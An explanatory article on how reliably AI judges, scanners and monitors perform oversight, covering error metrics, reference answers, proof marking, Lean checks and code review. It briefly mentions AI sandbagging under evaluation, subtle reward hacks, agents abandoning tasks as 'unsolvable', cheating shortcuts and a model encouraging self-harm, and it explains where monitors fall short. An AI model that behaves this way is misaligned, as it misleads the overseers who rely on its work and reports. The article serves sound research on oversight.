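# Which Oversight and Audit Tasks AI Models Can Perform Reliably, and Which Remain Hard

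## What oversight tasks are and how reliability is measured

Overseeing an AI system means checking whether its behaviour or output is acceptable. People have mostly done this themselves, by marking a model's answers, reading its conversations and trying to provoke bad behaviour before release. They now give more of this work to other AI models, largely because the systems under review produce far more text than people can read.

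A single research run by an AI agent can produce months of reading. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. In one run, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 received a brief based on an unpublished machine-learning paper and had to write a finished manuscript of its own. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, counted 554 tool calls by the main agent and 79 launches of helper agents. Together the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write, with 89% coming from the helpers. That is nearly ten million words, at a rough rate of three English words to four tokens. Reading them all at 250 words a minute would take a person about sixteen weeks of full-time work.

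Programming tasks can be similarly large. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a developer reports a 25-hour run in which the company's coding agent used about 13 million tokens and wrote about 30,000 lines of code.

Token counts can overstate how much a reviewer has to read, though. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take agents several hours, the median run used 7.6 million tokens and the largest 877.4 million, but text newly written by the models made up only about 0.5% of the total. Most of the rest was repetition, because the software around the agent sends the instructions and earlier tool results back to the model at every call. A reviewer can skip the repeats, but the remaining text is still long, and the step that matters may be a single line. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) write in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws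 in Agentic Benchmarks* that some evaluations use 100 million to 1 billion tokens per task and that manual review at that size is infeasible.

A transcript is the record of an agent's run: the instructions, the written reasoning, the tool calls and their results. A judge is a model used to give a verdict or score on another model's output. A scanner is a judge that reviews many transcripts to flag one named kind of fault, such as refusing to attempt the task. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more widely and also counts a plain keyword search as a scanner. A monitor is a judge that reviews an agent's actions or reasoning during deployment, either before each action or soon after it.

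In all of these arrangements, a person fixes the question beforehand. An investigator agent instead gets tools and an open question about a model or an incident, and must choose what to look at. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025) describes investigator agents that the research organisation Transluce trained to find situations in which a model shows a given behaviour. One of them produced a conversation in which a Qwen model encouraged a simulated depressed user to self-harm, a rare response that ordinary testing could easily miss.

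### What happened, what could happen, and why

In a 2026 essay, Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of Transluce, divided oversight questions about a model into what happened, what could have happened, and why it happened. Reading the research agent's transcript to see whether it invented a result answers a question about what happened. Searching for prompts that lead a coding assistant to insert malware concerns what could happen, since perhaps no user has typed such a prompt yet. Learning why a model behaves as it does requires an experiment in which someone changes the supposed cause, such as a phrase in the prompt or a batch of training data, and checks whether the behaviour changes too. Steinhardt applies each question to a model's outputs, internal activity and training data.

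Steinhardt argues for giving these tasks to models because many faults take a lot of work to find but comparatively little to confirm. It may take an enormous number of attempts to find a request that makes a coding assistant write malware, but a competent reader can check the code once it exists. Transluce's own searches for harmful behaviour covered more than 40 million tokens of input and used a judge to confirm the results. Easy confirmation also provides a training signal, so developers could train specialised overseers without waiting for general-purpose models to improve. As evidence, Steinhardt cites a 2024 experiment in which a small Llama model, fine-tuned to describe what makes a given neuron in a network fire, did better than the much larger GPT-4. The experimenters scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's real activity, so the task had an unusually clear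 measure of success.

Steinhardt cautions that although confirming a fault is easier than finding it, specifying exactly which behaviour counts often takes careful thought. Schwettmann makes the same point about sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with a user too readily), which people struggle to define consistently. Even refusal proved hard to define. Dubois and colleagues built a refusal scanner for cybersecurity exercises, then noticed agents that never refused in words but gave up and declared the exercise unsolvable. The team had to widen its definition of indirect refusal to include these cases.

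Transluce's follow-up, *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes turning oversight questions into short programs that anyone can run. One example tests for sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could because it is being tested. The program generates a batch of tasks, runs the model on each with and without a label announcing a safety evaluation, and has a judge rate the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. If the average falls by more than 1.5 points when the label is present, the program reports sandbagging. This result shows only how the model did on that test. Someone had to decide beforehand that 1.5 points was a sensible threshold and that the tasks resembled the ones that matter.

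One reader of Steinhardt's essay raised the harder problem that some faults may be difficult to confirm even when people examine them directly. For example, a reward hack (a way of scoring well without doing the task) could be subtle enough to fool expert programmers. Steinhardt replied that such faults will hopefully break down into simpler properties that people can verify. Research may not bear this out, and oversight depends on it most for the most worrying faults.

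### Measuring a reviewer

Suppose a reviewer, human or model, flags some items and leaves the rest, and suppose the truth about every item is known. Each item then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are faulty items the reviewer flagged, and false negatives (FN) are faulty items the reviewer missed. False positives (FP) are false alarms, and true negatives (TN) are faultless items left alone. With N items in all, the usual measures are:

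$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{TN}{TN+FP}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{base rate} = \frac{TP+FN}{N}$$

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of real faults that the reviewer flags. Specificity is the share of faultless items that the reviewer leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flags that turn out to be real faults, and the base rate is the share of all items that contain the fault. F1 combines precision and sensitivity into one number (their harmonic mean):

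$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two sets of labels after allowing for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the labels agree. The chance term $p_e$ depends on how often each side uses each label. If one side marks a share $a$ of the items as faulty and the other marks a share $b$, then $p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

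Suppose 20 of 1,000 transcripts are faulty, and a scanner has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It catches 18 of the 20 faulty transcripts but also flags 5% of the 980 faultless ones, which is 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 flagged transcripts are faulty, a precision of about 27%. If 500 of the transcripts were faulty, the same scanner would catch 450 of them and raise only 25 false alarms, a precision of about 95%.

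| | 20 of 1,000 faulty | 500 of 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 18 | 450 |
| Faults missed | 2 | 50 |
| False alarms | 49 | 25 |
| Precision | 27% | 95% |
| F1 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| Kappa against the truth | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 92.5% |

The scanner is the same in both columns. The share of unflagged transcripts that hide a fault also changes, from about one in 470 in the first column to about one in ten in the second. Plain accuracy is misleading in the first column, since a scanner that flagged nothing would score 98% there despite missing every fault.

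This matters because researchers often enrich their test material with faults, since natural ones are scarce. Mohl and colleagues, for example, planted artificial faults in transcripts while developing their scanners, but kept these out of the final test. Readers can infer little about ordinary use from a precision figure measured on an enriched set unless the researchers also report the base rate.

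Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, describe a real case from Meta in which they tested two judges on 1,000 items, 8.3% of which contained a violation. The first judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, but a precision of only 0.32. The second was more cautious, with a sensitivity of 0.57, a specificity of 0.92 and a precision of 0.41. The second judge scores higher on accuracy and F1, but Collot and colleagues prefer the first because it has higher balanced accuracy, the plain average of sensitivity and specificity, which does not change with the base rate. That argument is sound for their aim of comparing how often different models misbehave, but it doesn't make the first judge better for every purpose. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. Which is preferable depends on what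 happens after an item is flagged.

### Reliable enough for what

If a person will read every flagged transcript, the scanner in the worked example saves a lot of work. The person reads 67 transcripts instead of 1,000 and sees 18 of the 20 faults, and the false alarms only add some reading time. If the flag triggers a decision without review, so that a flagged run counts as cheating or a monitor stops the agent, 49 of the 67 decisions are wrong. Dubois and colleagues describe both scanners that bring up cases for people to review and scanners that trigger an immediate response.

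A third use is to estimate how common a fault is, and here the raw count misleads. The scanner flags 6.7% of the transcripts when 2% are faulty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

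In the example this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.02, the true rate. In practice, researchers have to estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity on a calibration set, a sample that people have also labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over into the corrected figure. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity that gives a positive verdict on 30% of items, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labelled examples are needed to bring the 95% confidence interval under ten percentage points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the size of the calibration set and what the confidence intervals cover. It also warns that when two models score almost the same, a small remaining bias can make the worse one look better.

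Even a poor scanner can do useful work if its weakness is known. Mohl and colleagues asked how many transcripts someone would have to check, finding nothing, before ruling out a fault rate of 5% or more in a benchmark. With 95% confidence the number $n$ has to satisfy

$$(1 - 0.05 \times \text{sensitivity})^n \le 0.05$$

A reviewer who never missed a fault would need 59 transcripts. Mohl and colleagues assumed that human reviewers have 80% sensitivity, which raises the number to about 75. For a scanner with 50% sensitivity, they calculated about 120. Missing half the faults therefore only doubles the sample, and a scanner can easily read the extra transcripts. But the calculation assumes that misses are random. If the scanner always overlooks one particular form of the fault, no number of clean results can rule that form out.

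### Grounded judgement and fallible labels

The figures so far all assume that someone knows the truth about each item. Sometimes the truth comes from a reference, which is something outside the reviewed text that determines the right verdict, such as a known answer, a test run or a formal proof. At other times, the reviewer has to know things about the work's purpose, context and stakes that are not in the text. A grounded judgement is a verdict based on a reference or on this kind of knowledge. Without either, a reviewer can only go by how the text reads.

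The research agent's manuscript offers an example of each. Its bibliography listed 46 works, whose existence can be checked outside the manuscript. Pilditch and colleagues looked them up in three public registries and verified 20. Another 8 had a matching title but no linked identifier, which left 18 unconfirmed. In the human-written paper behind the brief, only 4 of 69 references remained unconfirmed. A failed lookup doesn't prove that the agent invented a work, since registries have gaps, but the lookups identify the 18 entries that a person should check.

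Whether the agent divided its effort badly depends on what the evaluation was for. Claude Opus 4.7, used as a judge, labeled about three quarters of the run's tokens as writing and self-review, and about 22,000 tokens as working out a solution. The evaluation was meant to show whether agents can do original machine-learning research, and the brief called for a method that beat existing ones, so a reviewer who knows this has reason for concern. If the evaluators had only wanted to know whether an agent could test an existing method thoroughly and write up the outcome, the same division might be sensible. Searching for cheating raises a similar problem. The transcript alone may not reveal whether an agent took a shortcut that the task's designers meant to rule out, so Dubois and colleagues advise giving a scanner the intended solution.

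Where no reference exists, researchers usually compare a judge with human labels, and Lee and colleagues explicitly treat human evaluation as the truth. But people make mistakes too, and errors in their labels make the judge's scores less accurate. If the labellers in the worked example had overlooked four of the 20 faulty transcripts, any of those four that the scanner flagged would count as a false alarm. Dubois and colleagues consider one careful labeller sufficient for an objective feature, such as whether a tool call succeeded, but want several for harmfulness or tone, because people disagree about these and bring their own biases.

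Agreement among reviewers does not show that they are correct, because two people with the same blind spot can reach a kappa of 1, which is perfect agreement. In the analysis of the research run, Pilditch and colleagues had the judge label each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times by type of research activity. It gave the same label all five times for 474 of them, or 82%. They warn that this measures only how stable the labels are, and that showing the labels are correct would require independently collected human labels or some other outside check.

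It is hard to keep human labels independent of a scanner when people need its help to find flaws. Dubois and colleagues recommend that labellers not see a scanner's output before they decide. In the final test by Mohl and colleagues, the reviewers did see it, and the scanners found some flaws that people had found difficult or impossible to spot unaided. Hiding the flags would have left more of those flaws out of the human labels. But a reviewer who sees a doubtful flag can more easily go along with it, and a flaw that neither the scanner nor the reviewer notices is never counted, so sensitivity measured this way is probably too high.

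## Marking answers and mathematical proofs

Marking a short answer is easy for a model that has the right answer, because it only has to recognise, for example, that "0.5" and "one half" are the same number. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which presents benchmarks modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, describes its automatic marker for final answers as mostly a format-matching tool. Without the right answer, the model has to work out whether the response is correct, which can be as hard as answering the question.

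### Judges with and without the right answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, measured how much having the right answer affects a model's marking. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, spending about an hour on each. The questions came in pairs. In one pair, for example, the first question is about how an accounting standard treats short leases, and the second is about the effect of a particular telephone lease on a set of accounts. The researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older benchmark for chat models, and collected six models' answers to all 200 questions.

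Three people marked each of the 1,200 answers. For the finance questions, the markers were the same professionals, who had the worked answers and failed an answer if any part was wrong. All three markers gave the same definite verdict on 54% of the answers. The researchers dropped the 14% that had no clear majority verdict.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. Each marked the answers with no reference, with its own answer as the reference, and with a human-written reference. The researchers knew which questions each judge had answered correctly itself, so they could look at those questions separately. The table gives Cohen's kappa between three of the judges and the human markers when the judges marked one answer at a time.

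| Judge | Judge's own attempt at the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference answer, the judges marked poorly on questions they had got wrong themselves. The margins of error are wide (±0.14 for GPT-4o's 0.16), but Phi-4's agreement with the human markers also fell, from 0.48 on questions it had got right to 0.03 on those it had got wrong. The fifth judge, Yi 1.5 34B, agreed poorly with the human markers on both kinds of question. Giving the judges a human reference answer closed most of the gap. Qwen 2.5 7B did better with a human reference than the much larger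 GPT-4o did without a reference.

Having the judge answer the question first did not work as well as giving it a human-written reference. In a second test, where the judges had to pick the correct answer from a pair, GPT-4o's kappa on questions it had failed was 0.30 with no reference, 0.16 with its own answer as the reference and 0.83 with a human-written one. The judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written those answers themselves.

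Correct reference answers written by a model also helped the judges. On the questions that GPT-4o answered correctly, Krumdick and colleagues compared human-written references with GPT-4o's own answers, which people had checked. Across the five judges, kappa was 0.69 with the human references, 0.61 with the checked model answers and 0.46 with no reference. People may therefore only need to check a model's draft, which should take less time than writing an answer.

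These results probably overstate the benefit of a reference somewhat, because the human markers also had the worked answers. A judge given the same answers would tend to agree with the markers even where the answers were wrong. The judges are also 2024 models, and current ones could answer many more of these questions. But the link between a model's ability to answer a question and its ability to mark it is unlikely to be limited to finance. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues tested judges on mathematical reasoning in *From Calculation to Adjudication* and also found that easy problems are easy to judge. As models improve, the questions that a judge marks unreliably without a reference become the harder ones, which evaluators most want to ask.

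### When the answer key is wrong

A false reference can also make a judge perform worse than it would with no reference. Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the worked answers to reach a false result while keeping their style. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.21 with these false references, compared with 0.46 with no reference. Judges tended to mark correct answers wrong when they differed from the false reference. Occasionally, a judge identified the reference as wrong and graded the answer correctly.

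Real answer keys contain errors too. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and 15 of those answers were faulty. Some had the wrong result, and others had the right result but invalid reasoning. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, corrected FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Coding benchmarks have an equivalent fault when a bad test rejects a correct program.

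An error in the answer key penalises models that get the question right, so its effect grows as models improve. If a capable model's answer to a question repeatedly differs from the key, a person should check the key before counting the answer as a failure.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

A new and difficult set of questions may have no answer key, so experts have to mark the answers themselves. A judge could still reduce the work if experts marked a small sample and the judge marked the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge no more accurate than the model it marks can at most halve the number of expert labels needed.

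Suppose the aim is to estimate the share of a model's answers that are right. Write $s = 1$ if an expert would pass an answer and $s = 0$ otherwise, and write $\tilde{s}$ for the judge's verdict on the same answer. The judge marks a large number $N$ of answers, and both the judge and an expert mark another $n$. One way of combining the results is to take the judge's average and correct it by the average difference between expert and judge:

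$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \tilde{s}_j\right)$$

Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average however biased the judge is, because the second term measures the bias and removes it. If the judge is poor, the correction is noisy, and the estimate can be worse than one based on the expert labels alone. A refined version avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight when they correlate less with the expert's.

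The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the expert's marks and the judge's. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the expert labels count for at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times their actual number. Dorner and colleagues show that no other unbiased method can do better under their assumptions. Every mark is simply right or wrong, the answers are a random sample, and the method uses the verdicts without modelling how they depend on the question.

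They then assume that the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model is right. Under that assumption, $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half, so the factor cannot exceed 2.

Dividing the answers into four groups shows why. Let $A$ be the share that are right and pass the judge, $C$ the share that are right and fail, $D$ the share that are wrong and pass, and $E$ the share that are wrong and fail. The model is right on a share $b = A + C$ of the questions, and the judge agrees with the experts on $A + E$. If the judge's agreement is no higher than the model's score, then $A + E \le A + C$, which means $E \le C$. At least half of the answers that the judge fails are therefore right, so a failing mark from this judge is weak evidence of an error.

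That weakness limits how much expert work the verdicts can replace. Without a judge, the variance of a single expert label is $b(1-b)$. Once the judge's verdict is known, the remaining variance is

$$\frac{CE}{C+E} + \frac{AD}{A+D} \;\ge\; \frac{E}{2} + \frac{D}{2} = \frac{1-b}{2}$$

The inequality uses $C \ge E$ and $A \ge D$. The second holds because the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time. Dividing $b(1-b)$ by $(1-b)/2$ gives $2b$, so the saving is at most a factor of $2b$, which never exceeds 2.

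Suppose a new model answers 90% of questions correctly and the evaluators want a standard error of one percentage point. With experts alone, they need 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.01², or 900 labels. The table shows what three hypothetical judges would save, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. Out of every 1,000 answers, 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Typical weaker judge | Best judge the assumption allows | Judge more accurate than the model |
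|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers passed, of 900 | 800 | 800 | 890 |
| Wrong answers failed, of 100 | 60 | 100 | 90 |
| Agreement with experts | 86% | 90% | 98% |
| Expert labels needed | 756 | 500 | 189 |

The judge that agrees with the experts 86% of the time saves only 16% of the labels. A judge that passed every answer without reading it would agree with them 90% of the time here and save no labels.

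High agreement also doesn't guarantee a correct ranking of models. Suppose a judge's own answers serve as the key for a yes-or-no test, and two newer models both get right everything the judge gets right, plus some more. Each time a model correctly answers a question the judge got wrong, it loses a mark, so the better of the two models gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues calculate that a judge with agreement rate $r$ can only be trusted to rank two models whose true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. With 90% agreement that is 20 percentage points, while leading models often differ by one or two.

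In their experiments on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the savings were even smaller than the theorem permits. When judges gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when strong models marked the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below 2. Letting the judge express its confidence as a probability helped a little. The factor was then slightly above 2 when Llama 3.1 405B marked the weaker Llama 3 70B, but not when it marked the stronger Claude 3.5.

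The limit doesn't apply when marking is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor rises from 2 to 4, and a judge with a reliable answer key could do far better. Writing the key takes expert work, but evaluators can reuse it for every later model, whereas labels on one model's answers are of little use for judging the next model's.

### Marking a proof

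A reference solution is less useful for marking proofs than for marking numerical answers. Two valid proofs of the same theorem can have almost nothing in common apart from the conclusion, and a proof can reach a true conclusion through a step that doesn't follow, as some of the faulty MT-Bench answers did. The reference gives one way to prove the claim, but if a model's proof takes another route, the judge still has to follow the argument.

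Recent proof benchmarks allow for different methods in their marking schemes. For *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model drafted a scheme for each competition problem, and experts used it to mark proofs from 0 to 7. The researchers told the experts to treat the scheme as a guide to the expected solution, so that a novel method could still earn full marks. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) gives similar instructions to model judges. Its prompt includes a reference solution and a scheme listing checkpoints, mark deductions and steps that earn no marks, but describes the scheme as advisory.

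The schemes need checking too, because experts judged only about 85% of the model-written ones to be reasonable and of high quality. A judge following a poor scheme could go wrong in the same way as the finance judges that were given false answers, although an advisory scheme should do less damage.

Experts don't always agree on a mark either. In the same dataset, 41% of the proofs had marks from more than one expert. Those marks were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, and in the other eighth of cases they differed by at least two points out of seven. Comparing a model with one expert is therefore a limited test, because a model that differs from that expert by two points on one proof in eight might be as consistent as a second expert would be.

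*QEDBENCH* (2026) puts much more human effort into its reference marks. It compares automatic marking of university-level proofs with marks from 48 people with PhD-level training in mathematics or theoretical computer science, who spent more than 1,000 hours in total. They worked only on problems from areas they had published in. Where possible, two experts marked each problem independently and a third settled disagreements. The marking scale gives 0.25 to a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 to one that is merely badly explained in places. These can be difficult to tell apart because a missing step may be routine to a specialist or may contain the whole difficulty of the problem.

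The automatic proof marker in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had all the material a marker could reasonably expect: the problem, the proof, a reference solution and specific marking guidelines. The researchers found it a reasonable stand-in for human marking and recommended it for tracking future models. They still based their own main results on expert marks because they did not consider the systems available in November 2025 a perfect substitute. Newer models may well mark better, but these were also competition problems with known solutions.

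Research problems are harder to mark because there may be no reference solution and few people who can follow the argument. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge that mathematicians set using questions from their own research. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to tell without expert review whether such proofs are correct.

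### What a Lean check establishes

A proof written for a computer can avoid much of this difficulty. In the programming language Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a program to check every step. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written follows from the definitions and axioms used, barring a bug in the checker. This holds whether a person or a model wrote the proof, and however persuasive the explanation is. Rejection is less informative, because the program also rejects a sound argument if its translation into Lean leaves something out.

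The check doesn't establish that the formal statement means what its author intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so Lean will accept a proof that $n - (n+1) = 0$ for every natural number $n$, which is false in ordinary arithmetic. A theorem is also trivially true if nothing satisfies its assumptions. Someone who understands the problem has to read the statement and all the definitions it relies on, and confirm that they express the original question. This is usually far less reading than the proof, though the definitions in an advanced field can be intricate.

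One safeguard is to settle the statement before any model attempts a proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a benchmark of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them, and each has a formal statement in Lean that an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. The benchmark needs no answer key, so it avoids errors caused by wrong answers in a key. But if a formal statement is wrong, a model could solve a different and perhaps much easier problem.

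A written proof can also differ from its formal version. In September 2026 OpenAI released a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

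A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the paper and found that they did not match. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen believes the code does contain a solution to the problem, so the mismatch is unlikely to invalidate the result. OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the successful check supports the theorem but provides no assurance about the paper's argument, which mathematicians have been trying to understand.

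A dispute over physics depended on the meaning of the word "exists". On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematical framework behind much of particle physics, exists in the mathematician's sense of being well defined. It initially withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists considered what to do with it. The group later released the Lean code with an assessment.

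*The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence. The official description of the Millennium problem explicitly excludes that form unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. OpenAI had described the result as one part of the prize problem, and the post disputes even that. Rerunning the checker cannot settle this objection, because even a correct proof may establish a weaker form of existence than the problem requires.

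Lean also does not check whether a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes how the model formalised every argument in Lean. But experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent work without properly citing it. OpenAI had claimed in its press release that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade, and people who knew the literature were needed to correct that claim.

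### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The company described the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledged that proofs that had not been formally checked could contain errors.

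Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, an OpenAI representative put the share released without full verification at about half. The figures don't quite match, perhaps because they count different things, but either way a large part of the collection depended on someone reading the proofs.

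OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, a day after releasing 722 (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions. Fakti.bg credits an internal audit at OpenAI with finding the problems, while Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts.

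The three withdrawals amount to 0.4% of the manuscripts, but this figure is a poor guide to how many contain serious errors, because it reflects only what people found in a day, in a collection too large for anyone to have read. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to emerge. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to turn out to be correct or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean check.

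A random sample would give a better estimate. As with transcripts, finding no serious errors in a sample of 59 would rule out an error rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, provided the experts noticed every serious error. The manuscripts make such errors difficult to notice. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive about the ones he read, and found that they cited other mathematicians better.

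Asking another model for a verdict did not help much. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes showing one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. It called the result "a serious hallucination" and sensibly advised against citing it without a complete expert audit. This was one informal test, in which the judge had no reference and was marking a research problem that it may well have been unable to solve. Krumdick and colleagues found judges least reliable under those conditions, so the verdict is weak evidence, as a favourable one would have been.

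The same essay quotes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight into the bin". A successful Lean check of such a paper could establish that the theorem is true without helping anyone understand why.

Mathematicians may start using a result before anyone has checked it. One of the October manuscripts claims to prove a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium problems. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said the result had removed several technical complications from his own work. But the proof was still unverified in late November, as 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays from the Financial Times, and Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. If it contains an error, any work that relies on it will need checking too, as with the two manuscripts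 OpenAI withdrew because they depended on a third.

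## Reviewing code changes

Programmers who share a codebase usually propose each change as a pull request, which shows reviewers what the change adds and removes. A reviewer then decides whether to merge it into the main version by judging whether it does what it is meant to do, whether it breaks anything that worked before, and whether the project should accept it as written.

Automated tests can settle much of the first two points by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought to write down, and they rarely reveal that a change duplicates existing code or will be hard for other programmers to follow. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI code reviewers, notes that review depends on context outside the changed lines, on what the change's author intended, and on design judgements on which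 even expert reviewers disagree.

### Changes that pass the tests

SWE-bench is a widely used benchmark for coding agents. Each task comes from a resolved bug report or request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the text of the report and the code from before the fix. Its change must then pass tests it hasn't seen, some of which failed on the old code and some of which already passed. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that engineers screened in 2024.

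METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, compared the test results with the judgments of maintainers, the people who decide what a project merges. In its study, published in March 2026, four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks. The changes came from five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. For the main analysis, the maintainers saw only changes that had passed the tests. METR did not tell them where each change came from, and asked for the main reason whenever they would not merge one.

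The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. They accepted only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary between reviewers and over time. METR therefore counted a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%, so a model whose changes were acceptable on 34% of tasks would score 50%. The models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests after this adjustment, and about 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject about half of the changes that pass the tests.

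Some of the rejected changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code in the project, faults that the tests are supposed to catch. The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

Agents may still be able to write acceptable changes. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after feedback, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally use. Models released since may well do better. The more lasting finding is that a test pass rate can greatly overstate how much of the work a project would accept.

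### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts at each. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The engineers found that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) were extremely difficult or impossible to pass because of faults in the tests or the description.

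In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality beyond the description. One of these tasks described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a pull request that fixed three. A further 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

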